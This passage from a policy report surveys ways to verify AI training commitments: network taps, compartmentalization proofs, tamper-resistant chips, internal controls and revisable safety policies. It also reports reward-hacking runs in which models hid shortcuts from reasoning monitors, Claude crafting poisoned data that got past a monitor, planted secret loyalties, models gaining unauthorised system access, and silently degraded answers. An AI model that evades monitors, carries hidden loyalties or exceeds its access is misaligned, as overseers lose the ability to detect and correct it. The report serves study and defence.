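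| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden work | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their usual means | Other parties find the evidence hard to check |

The three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, since whistleblowing needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Chip security features could eventually give the most precise view of what a chip had done, but hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

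Baker and colleagues still concluded that states could eventually become confident in all six layers. They had a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, though many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) develops the network-tap layer into a fuller design. The design is meant to work with existing AI hardware, so that states could install it within weeks or months of an agreement. It appears in a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

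The data centre's owner would group its servers into units that communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A tap on each cable would hash all the traffic and send the signed hashes to the verifier. The owner would keep the traffic itself, or be able to recreate it exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such taps for every wire between a computing cluster and the outside world.

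Later, the verifier would choose some of the hashes at random. The owner would have to bring the matching data into a sealed facility on its own site. The facility would contain three small computing clusters with separately sourced hardware and software, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would repeat the computation that supposedly produced the traffic, and a short verdict would leave the facility only if all three agreed.

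The owner would fail the check if it could not produce the data or if the data did not match the hash. If the repeated computation gave a different result, or the three clusters disagreed, the two sides would investigate, because the cause could be either cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the procedure for settling such cases to future negotiation.

Unlike attested hardware, the design does not require the verifier to trust the chip maker. Cankaya thinks a chip that two rival states both trust is close to impossible, so each side relies on its own equipment and checks the other's output. The only parts both sides would have to inspect are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that copy an optical signal. They would still need guards, cameras and random inspections to make sure nobody had bypassed the taps.

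The network witness in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* is a similar device, but it mainly serves to tie the proofs to a declared run. Cankaya's taps are also meant to expose undeclared work. Nearly all traffic leaving a monitored unit should be reproducible from its inputs and the work the owner declared, so secret training should produce traffic that the declared work cannot explain.

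Legitimate training makes it harder to rule out other training. A unit that only answers users' prompts can be as small as a few hundred chips and exchanges little data with the outside. Training may spread over an entire cluster, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or monitor the much heavier traffic between its parts. A company that develops frontier models trains all the time, so it is harder to verify than one that only runs them.

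Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and invites experts to correct it. Some parts do not yet exist in the required form, including the device that would strip hidden messages out of network traffic. No one has yet tested whether the system can meet its cost target, which is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%.

### Can a data centre prove that it only runs finished models?

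Cankaya's verifier learns what a data centre is doing by having small samples of its work repeated. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the narrower question of whether any frontier training is taking place there. It aims to answer this without making the developer reveal confidential information or stop serving users.

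The approach relies on a difference between inference and training. A finished model's reply depends only on fixed weights and the text of one conversation, so anyone who has both can reproduce it with a fairly small computation. The result of a frontier training run depends on all the data used so far. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 15 million times as many as even a million-token conversation contains.

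The paper roughly defines compartmentalized work as work that divides into small, separate pieces in this way. Its central claim is that inference naturally has this property and frontier training necessarily lacks it. It sets out protocols, called proofs of compartmentalization, for checking whether a data centre's work has the property. It also argues that no data centre could pass them while training a frontier model, even with a training method designed to deceive the verifier.

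Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on this idea with a simpler measure, a cap on the traffic in and out of each group of servers. The cap would allow enough traffic for inference but far too little for efficient frontier training. The company is developing the system, which is aimed at new models larger than any that exist today, and says its guarantees are weaker for smaller ones. It has not yet implemented the design or tested it against people trying to defeat it.

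*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical of measures of this kind and judges that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, especially against reinforcement learning.

### What if the second run is small?

All these proposals focus on large amounts of computing, which makes sense if the aim is to stop someone from secretly building a more capable model. Cankaya's standard is that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". But a run that is tiny by these standards can break a promise about safety training, because building the model, the work that takes the most computing, is already done.

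Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, about 1.5 million times fewer than the largest K2-Horizon model used in pre-training. Under Shavit's assumptions, even a training run a hundredth the size of GPT-3's would occupy only one or two chips for a month, so inspectors would have to examine almost every chip every month to have a 90% chance of finding it. The contrast that proofs of compartmentalization rely on would also be smaller, since 10 million tokens is only ten times the length of a million-token conversation.

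Shavit's framework does not apply to small-scale training, although Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm. Once a model exists, people can also copy its weights without detection. Shavit considers it unacceptable to enforce rules on small runs through the hardware, because governments would have to monitor people's personal computers. Shavit leaves it to future research to determine how a developer could prove that a chip had taken part only in a short run.

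Shavit suggests that governments could use the framework to require safety training. Shavit argues that developers skip this training because of the cost, and may prefer to use a safer model once they have paid for it. That is plausible when the problem is competition between companies, but the requirement would offer little protection when an owner or a government specifically wants the safeguards removed.

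Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They explain that verification often relies on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from noise. Their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, for example, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. They see some benefit in this limit because it leaves governments less room for overreach, but note that a frontier model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous.

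Cankaya asks readers what scale of secret training would matter and leaves the question open. The answer depends on what was promised. A state that has agreed to slow AI development might reasonably ignore a run that uses a few chips, but someone relying on a developer's promise to preserve a model's safety training could not.

### Watching the altered model instead

A verifier that cannot find a small training run might still find the model it produced. Cankaya wants to be able to verify, among other rules, that developers run only approved models, even for internal use. If a developer put an altered model on monitored servers and declared it as the approved one, the sealed facility would often get different replies when it repeated the work with the approved weights.

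The chance of catching this depends on how much the developer uses the altered model, and hardly at all on how much training it took to make. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 0.1% of the work, whatever the size of the data centre. If the altered model handled one request in a million, the same number of checks would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The checks would almost certainly catch a developer that secretly replaced the model serving all its customers, but probably not one that kept an altered copy for occasional use. They would also miss a copy that ran on unmonitored machines.

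It also matters who does the checking. Shavit's main examples are a government overseeing companies on its own territory and states checking one another. A government that had ordered the retraining would have no reason to expose it. Cankaya's design allows for this by assuming that a government and all its companies may work together to deceive a foreign verifier. A developer that wanted protection from its own government would then have to let a rival state or another outside body monitor its data centres, and its government would have to permit this.

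The remaining possibility is to control copies of the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip security features and network taps might show that a frontier model's weights stay encrypted, that only monitored chips can decrypt them, and that the verifier knows about every use. Nobody could then secretly retrain the model on an unmonitored machine, because the machine could not read the weights. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the security features and the taps for now. Some developers already restrict access to their weights for their own security, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems to make weights harder to steal.

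## Can a developer be stopped from deviating, or only caught?

Encrypting a model's weights so that only approved chips can read them would block a deviation before it happened, but few published schemes attempt this. Under most published schemes, a developer that swaps its training data or skips a promised safety stage can still finish the run and use the model, but it can't produce a valid proof, or it risks failing a random check.

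Evidence like this deters a developer only if someone carries out the check, is free to report the result, and can get the developer punished. If these three conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, a deviation leads to a penalty only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). A verifier that has promised to keep the developer's data secret might find a violation but be unable to publish the details. Customers who read about a violation might have no better supplier to switch to.

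*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to cheat undetected, so a seal that shows tampering is enough to deter it. An overt adversary will break the seal openly and carry on, so only hardware that stops working when tampered with can hold it to a promise about the future. An owner who openly decides to remove a model's safeguards is an overt adversary, as is a government that orders their removal.

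### Chips that enforce rules

Petrie and Aarne's report is part of a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The series proposes security additions to AI chips called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A sealed enclosure would hold one or more AI chips and a separate guarantee processor. The processor's design would be public so that anyone could inspect it. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions going to or from an AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can block whatever breaks its rules.

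During training, the developer's software would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as the chip performed it. The guarantee processor would recalculate a random part of the result to confirm the declaration, add the operation to a log, and regularly check the log against the rules. It would also encrypt everything that left the enclosure, and so control which other chips could read it.

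This encryption matters most for small secret training runs, which inspectors who count chips would probably miss. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule under which a powerful model's weights could never move to an unprotected chip. Nobody could then fine-tune a copy on a few ordinary machines, because they could not decrypt it.

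The enclosure has to protect its contents from someone with tools and time. One option is to build a conductive mesh into the walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts it. When the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone disconnects the power.

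Similar enclosures already protect small processors that handle encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, and knew of no public break of any of them. AI chips are harder to enclose because the enclosure must let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single NVIDIA B200, and let technicians replace chips that fail. Petrie and Aarne also think that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is unknown. A government would have to break into thousands of devices to train a large model, but might need only a few to fine-tune an existing one.

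Building the additions into new chips would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones at the frontier. Even if manufacturers had started when the report came out in 2025, the process would have ended between about 2029 and 2033. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they recommend modifying the network card that connects existing chips. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate projects add up to at least 50 person-years.

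That faster plan gives up most of the enforcement. It aims for an enclosure that shows tampering and gives lower priority to one that resists it, partly because Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant enclosures anyway to protect their weights. The most detailed proposal for blocking deviations would therefore probably start as another way to detect them.

A simpler form of enforcement might work on existing chips. Modified firmware could make a chip stop unless it regularly received a new licence, and a regulator could issue licences only to developers whose evidence was satisfactory. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licence has to expire because a developer controls what reaches its own chips and could block an order to stop, but it cannot forge a renewal. Physical attacks on the firmware would still be possible, and chip makers would have to cooperate.

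A chip can enforce only what it can check. A cap on computation is fairly easy to express as a rule. The hardest promise to bind is again the one about safety training, such as a promise that a model was trained to follow a particular written constitution. Petrie and colleagues call verifying this an open problem, even though the hardware should in principle have access to the necessary information.

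### Who can change the rules?

FlexHEG rules have to be changeable because AI methods change and software has bugs. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. With five parties and a threshold of three, the developer can't change the rules alone, and an urgent fix can still go through if two parties are unreachable. But any three parties can change anything, including the list of who may sign. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest different thresholds for different changes, with a large majority needed to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a setting within an agreed range.

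*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the series, applies this to agreements between states. In its basic arrangement, every approver must sign every change. This makes abuse difficult, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. An approver could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. To prevent this, some fraction of the approvers could extend the current version. But if that fraction were small, a few approvers could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. Keeping the signing keys in hardware that numbers every signature might stop approvers from signing two conflicting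 versions, but the details still need research.

The same paper argues that enforcement could make an agreement less stable than monitoring would. If the parties only monitor one another, each can respond as soon as it detects cheating. If hardware enforces the rules, a party that secretly finds a way around them gains a lead while its rivals remain locked in. In the paper's simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *W*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first party to cheat wins with probability *p*. Cheating does not pay if

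*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

The paper suggests *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 74%. If quick detection keeps *p* at 60%, cheating is worth 0.81 and the agreement holds. If locked-in rivals raise *p* to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08. These values are guesses, and the model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. But the reasoning would also apply to competing companies that used the same hardware, especially if one software flaw could unlock every chip at once.

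Unlike a chip that only produces evidence, a chip that enforces rules also gives power to whoever writes them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that rule-makers could control how people used the devices at very little cost to themselves.

### Controls inside the company

A developer doesn't need new chips to make it harder for its own staff to deviate. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list the main measures in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They recommend keeping training data on write-once storage, which lets people add files but not alter them, and re-hashing the files regularly. Several people would have to approve any change to a dataset, and a log would record every filter applied to it. Before a new model went into service, several people would have to approve it, and someone independent would confirm that its weights matched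 the approved checkpoint.

Banerjee and Aarne also want copies of the data in several distant locations. They don't ask for an outside auditor to hold one, but that would add protection, because the developer's staff could not secretly replace a copy they did not control. Developers might prefer to give the auditor only hashes, which would still expose a change but could not be used to restore the original data.

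These measures protect stored files better than they protect a run in progress. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving the weights, data batch and settings for every step would give a full record, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to overwhelm storage. They also say many of their measures slow staff down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

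Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) gives some idea of how far companies have got. Forethought is a research group, and the note concerns attackers who secretly train a model to serve a particular person or country. It sets out three levels of protection:

| Level | Audits the finished model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
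|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

The author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. If so, an insider could fine-tune a separate copy and swap it for the audited model without tampering with the main training run. The author considers Plan A the only sensible long-term solution and thinks companies will more likely than not adopt it before such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI could by then do much of the engineering. The note is explicitly rough, and its view of current practice is not based on a survey.

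At least one developer has said it wants to move in this direction. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

These controls are most convincing against a junior engineer. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders "often have override authority on security controls", can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews meant to catch them. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability.

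Requiring several approvals does little about this if all the approvers work for the person making the demand, because that person can dismiss anyone who refuses. Write-once storage has a similar weakness, because an executive who can't alter the old records can order staff to start a new set. To constrain a company's leaders, at least one necessary key has to belong to someone they can't dismiss or replace.

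### The access cards that Apple destroyed

Apple has given up its own override in iCloud Keychain, which stores people's passwords and lets them recover those passwords after losing a device. According to Apple's platform security guide, the recovery records sit behind a cluster of hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers built to guard secret keys.

Users have ten attempts to prove who they are. After several failures the cluster locks the record, and the user has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failure the cluster destroys the record, and the backup is permanently lost. Apple also requires a majority of the cluster to agree before the cluster releases a record.

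The modules' firmware contains these limits. Changing the firmware required administrative access cards, and Apple says it has destroyed them. Any attempt to alter the firmware or reach the private key makes the cluster delete the key. Apple's executives would therefore be unable to allow an eleventh guess, even if they wanted to.

According to CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016), Apple destroyed the cards in a blender. The article considers an obvious compromise, in which Apple's chief executive and the director of the FBI would each keep a copy in a safe, but warns that this would not be a simple solution. Any surviving card would restore the override and give people a reason to steal the card or demand its use.

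Apple's example shows that a large company can permanently give up a power over its own product and keep selling it, though the evidence is mostly Apple's own account. The comparison with AI training is limited because the module's task is simple. It checks a credential, releases a record if the credential is correct, and deletes the record after ten failed attempts. Apple could work out the correct behaviour in advance and had little reason to expect it to change.

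Training teams can't do this, as the mid-run repairs to K2-Horizon and Evon showed. A pipeline that deleted its keys whenever someone edited the code would have failed in both projects. The comparison works better for small, stable parts of a binding scheme, such as the code that counts signatures on an update. Even there, the designers would have to plan far ahead. For example, Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that quantum computers could not forge, which nobody could add later to permanently frozen code.

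### Why promises get revised

The best argument for irrevocable commitments is that companies change the ones they can revoke. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Its central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

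Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The capability levels had proved much harder to measure than the company expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

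Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the remaining levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

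The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who contrasted the new approach with being tied to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments,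 thinks it was a mistake to make them so specific.

A technical lock might have kept the pause in force, but only if someone could have determined when to apply it. Anthropic's own specialists could not say with confidence whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. A chip could have enforced a substitute, such as a limit on computation, but that would have been a different commitment from pausing at those thresholds.

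Commitments of this kind also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. Four came in the five months after version 3.0. Some may have been minor corrections, but a developer that had locked the first version could not have made even those.

### What a lock would also lock in

The main argument against making a commitment irrevocable is that it may contain errors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic tries to train into its models, says that training is far from perfect, that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that people need to be able to find and correct these. It also says that parts of the document itself will likely look misguided later, perhaps deeply wrong. If Anthropic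 had irrevocably bound its training to the January 2026 text, it would also have bound itself to any mistakes in that text.

The hardware cannot distinguish removing a safeguard from repairing one, because both involve further training on new data and produce new weights. A lock strong enough to stop an owner from making a model more dangerous would also stop a safety team from fixing a newly discovered flaw, unless someone with the authority to unlock it could tell the two apart.

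A rule that allowed only improvements would avoid this if anyone could write it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a ratchet, under which rules can change in only one direction. Its version lets rules become only more permissive, which protects users from new restrictions but stops anyone from forcing them to install a security fix. A promise about safety training would need a ratchet that let rules become only stricter, and the hardware would need a definition of "safer". Counting refusals would not work, because a model that refused everything would score best, and Askell and colleagues regard excessive caution as a real harm. The same paper says more generally that restrictions on future rules are hard to express precisely enough for a machine.

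Mistakes in the lock could be permanent. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback set of rules that nobody could revoke, so that people would keep some use of their chips whatever the rule-makers did. If the fallback rules turned out to have a security flaw, repairing it would require the cooperation of every user, including those exploiting the flaw.

### Commitments that expire

Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments as a compromise between evidence and imposed rules. The owner of the chips locks them to a set of rules for a fixed period and can prove to others that it has done so. During that period even the owner cannot remove the rules. Afterwards the owner can renew them, change them or let them lapse.

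To avoid a sudden lapse, owners would promise to renew well before each commitment ran out. If a developer made six-month commitments and renewed them every three months, a missed renewal would give everyone else three months' notice. Two competitors could each make a commitment on condition that the other did the same, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

A longer lock period gives more protection but also makes any mistake in the commitment last longer. A three-year lock on the original Responsible Scaling Policy would have run until September 2026 and blocked all eight revisions. A three-month lock would have delayed the February 2026 revision by three months at most.

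| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign | Any change that one of them opposes | One approver can block an urgent fix |
| *k* of *n* approvers must sign | A change by the developer alone | Enough approvers collude or come under the same pressure |
| Rules can only loosen | New and abusive restrictions | Nobody can add a needed restriction or force a security fix |
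| Permanent fallback rules | A complete shutdown of someone's chips | Nobody can reliably repair a flaw in them |
| Fixed-term commitment | Withdrawal before the term ends | Errors stay until then, and the owner can wait |

Joint approval is the only arrangement in the table that could allow an urgent repair and still stop a determined owner indefinitely, but it depends on approvers who understand the change and can refuse it. A fixed term doesn't require approvers, and it gives staff, customers and regulators time to object. But an owner who can ignore their objections only has to wait for the term to end.

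## Does a proven training run show that the model is safe?

A developer could commit to its data, its objective and a safety stage, keep to all three until the commitment expires, and prove it. The proof would show only that the run followed its specification. People who rely on the model care more about whether the specification was good and whether the system they are using behaves as intended, and the proof establishes neither.

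In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its origins. If that account is right, the training specification did not include this behaviour, and a proof that xAI had trained the model as specified would still have been valid.

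### A penalty in the wrong place

In reinforcement learning, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, which developers call reward hacking. One way to catch it is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model that reads this reasoning can spot shortcuts far more effectively than one that sees only actions and outputs.

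Google avoids going further and penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that did this by accident. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

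These percentages measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 by the end and didn't mention about 46. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

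If Google had attested the faulty run, the certificate would have been valid, because the misplaced penalty was part of the software Google loaded. Replaying the run or proving it in zero knowledge would not have exposed the mistake either.

An attestation could still have helped someone reviewing the code. The reviewer might have noticed that the code broke Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning, and the attestation would have confirmed that Google ran this code. Afterwards, it would have helped Google find which other runs had used the same grading program. But Google had to measure the model's behaviour to discover what the penalty did to the model.

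Even a correctly written objective can have effects a reviewer would not expect. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the objective made agents more capable and better aligned when the optimisation was light, so the same grading code may help in a short run and do harm in a longer one. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats earlier experiments on open models and examines a common penalty in the objective for drifting too far from the starting model. Models trained with the penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without it showed more misaligned behaviour in other tests.

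Developers may also be wrong about which part of training makes a model safe. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pre-training combined with fine-tuning on demonstrations, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and does not claim the same is true of other models. A developer that had promised to prove that it had run a safety stage based on reinforcement learning might therefore have committed to a stage that contributed little to safety. Current cryptographic proposals also leave out the reinforcement learning stage.

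### Data that pass the screen

Developers usually screen training data by having a program, often another language model, flag anything concerning. A developer could commit to the screened dataset and prove that it trained the model on nothing else. This would not show that the model is safe, because data that passes the screen can still be harmful.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested that assumption at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to produce training data that would misalign a small research model, and to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

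The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor it had to get past. The results therefore apply mainly to an insider who can query the monitor, rather than an outsider who cannot. Anthropic uses such monitors alongside other defences and never deployed the resulting models. The experiment does show that a developer could truthfully prove that every item passed the screen and that training used only those items, yet still end up with a misaligned model.

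A small amount of data may be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. At 4 kilobytes each, 250 documents would take up one megabyte. If a dataset the size of K2-Horizon's were split into a million shards, that would be about a twentieth of one shard. An auditor who re-runs only a sample of steps can miss changes this small when the developer has not declared them. If the documents are in the declared dataset, even an auditor who re-ran every step would find nothing wrong, because the developer trained the model exactly as declared.

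### What investigators can do with a committed dataset

A committed dataset becomes more useful once someone suspects a problem. If there is also a proof that the run used the committed data, investigators can check that they have received the complete original and not a copy from which someone has deleted evidence.

They can also examine the same data again with better tools. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using examples from their experiment to test and improve future monitors. An improved monitor could then search datasets that passed an older one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that data can appear innocuous at each stage in isolation, so it might also help to examine all the stages together, which an auditor could do with linked records of every stage.

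A second look at records can matter, as Anthropic found when investigating a different kind of record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

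Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. Hashes published in advance would have let an outsider check that no transcripts were missing, but no one could have searched for incidents using the hashes alone. A committed dataset likewise helps only if someone keeps the data and investigators are allowed to read it.

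### The model is only part of the system

Users of a commercial AI service rarely deal with the weights alone. The developer may add hidden instructions, filter requests and replies, or send some questions to another model. Each of these can change the answer without changing how the model was trained.

For example, Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, published on 9 June 2026, which said that Anthropic's terms of service prohibited using the model for "frontier LLM development". If a classifier detected such use, the system would silently make Fable's answers worse. According to the card, it could do this by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or applying a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

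Claude's Constitution says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought argues that the silent degradation plausibly went against this commitment, even though the training target had not changed. After a public outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy. Now, when the classifier detects frontier development work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and users can see the switch.

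A proof of Fable's training would have been equally valid before and after the reversal. Proofs of inference, such as those FlashProve produces, might have exposed only some of the methods. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the reply would no longer come from the committed model. Steering vectors change the calculation but not the weights, so a proof of the full calculation should fail. A changed prompt affects neither the weights nor the calculation, and a user could detect it only if the proof also covered the model's entire input. Under the new policy, a complete account of the service would have to cover Opus 4.8 and the classifier as well as Fable.

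The case also shows that ordinary disclosure can work. Anthropic had described the degradation in its system card, people objected publicly, and the company changed course, all without cryptography. But users could learn from the disclosure only that some answers would be worse, not whether a particular answer they received was one of them.

Forethought worries more about changes that companies do not disclose. A developer can introduce or withdraw a conditional change quickly and apply it to a single demographic group, political party or person, which makes it much harder to notice than a change in the training target. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to secretly degrade or alter answers, and to disclose any conditional changes prominently. It also suggests that companies apply their published standards to the whole deployed system, or write a separate "system spec" to cover it,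 so that employees have a clear standard for reporting violations. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection and expects that companies will eventually need outside verification.

### How a proof can narrow an audit

If a model behaves suspiciously and nobody has proved anything about its training, the cause could be undeclared data, an extra round of fine-tuning, a swapped checkpoint or a grading program that differs from the published one. A complete proof, combined with a check that the deployed weights match, would rule out all of these, though a proof based on random samples would rule out less. With a complete proof, auditors could concentrate on the declared data and objective, how the model generalised from them, and whatever the developer added at deployment.

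This could be especially useful in the search for secret loyalties. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when it advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users being told. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as a directive in a published specification. Secret loyalties are designed to escape that scrutiny, so finding them takes technical work.

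The paper also argues that a secret loyalty gives defenders a starting point for finding it, because it has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors can list plausible principals, put the model in situations where each one's interests are at stake, and compare its behaviour with how it treats similar people or organisations. They have no such starting point when a model has become misaligned in some general way.

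Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this, but also show how hard the search is. They gave small research models a hidden loyalty to one politician and tested several ways of auditing them by conversation alone. Auditors who did not know which politician it was failed with all five standard techniques. When they did know, the best technique, direct questioning, exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts on the four main models. Auditors who knew everything about the loyalty could confirm it by comparing the politician with alternatives. In one test, they found loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the true politician and 4% to 8% for four alternatives. The comparison was necessary because some models that had not been trained to be loyal also gave answers that looked loyal.

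To test every possibility, auditors would need 100,000 conversations if there were 50 possible principals, 100 circumstances that might trigger the loyalty and 20 test conversations for each combination. The training data could help them shorten the list. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations, and it gave its highest rating to only a few. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven top-rated conversations were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three top-rated conversations was. Even one planted conversation could give auditors a possible principal to test.

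The commitment prevents a developer from handing reviewers a cleaned copy of the data, but reviewers would still need to read far more than 100 conversations to find something rare. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers might produce data with nothing for reviewers to find.

### Which checks should accompany a proof?

| Possible problem | Would a valid proof of training expose it? | Check that might |
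|---|---|---|
| The developer used undeclared data or skipped a stage | Yes, if the proof covers enough of the run | Re-running more steps |
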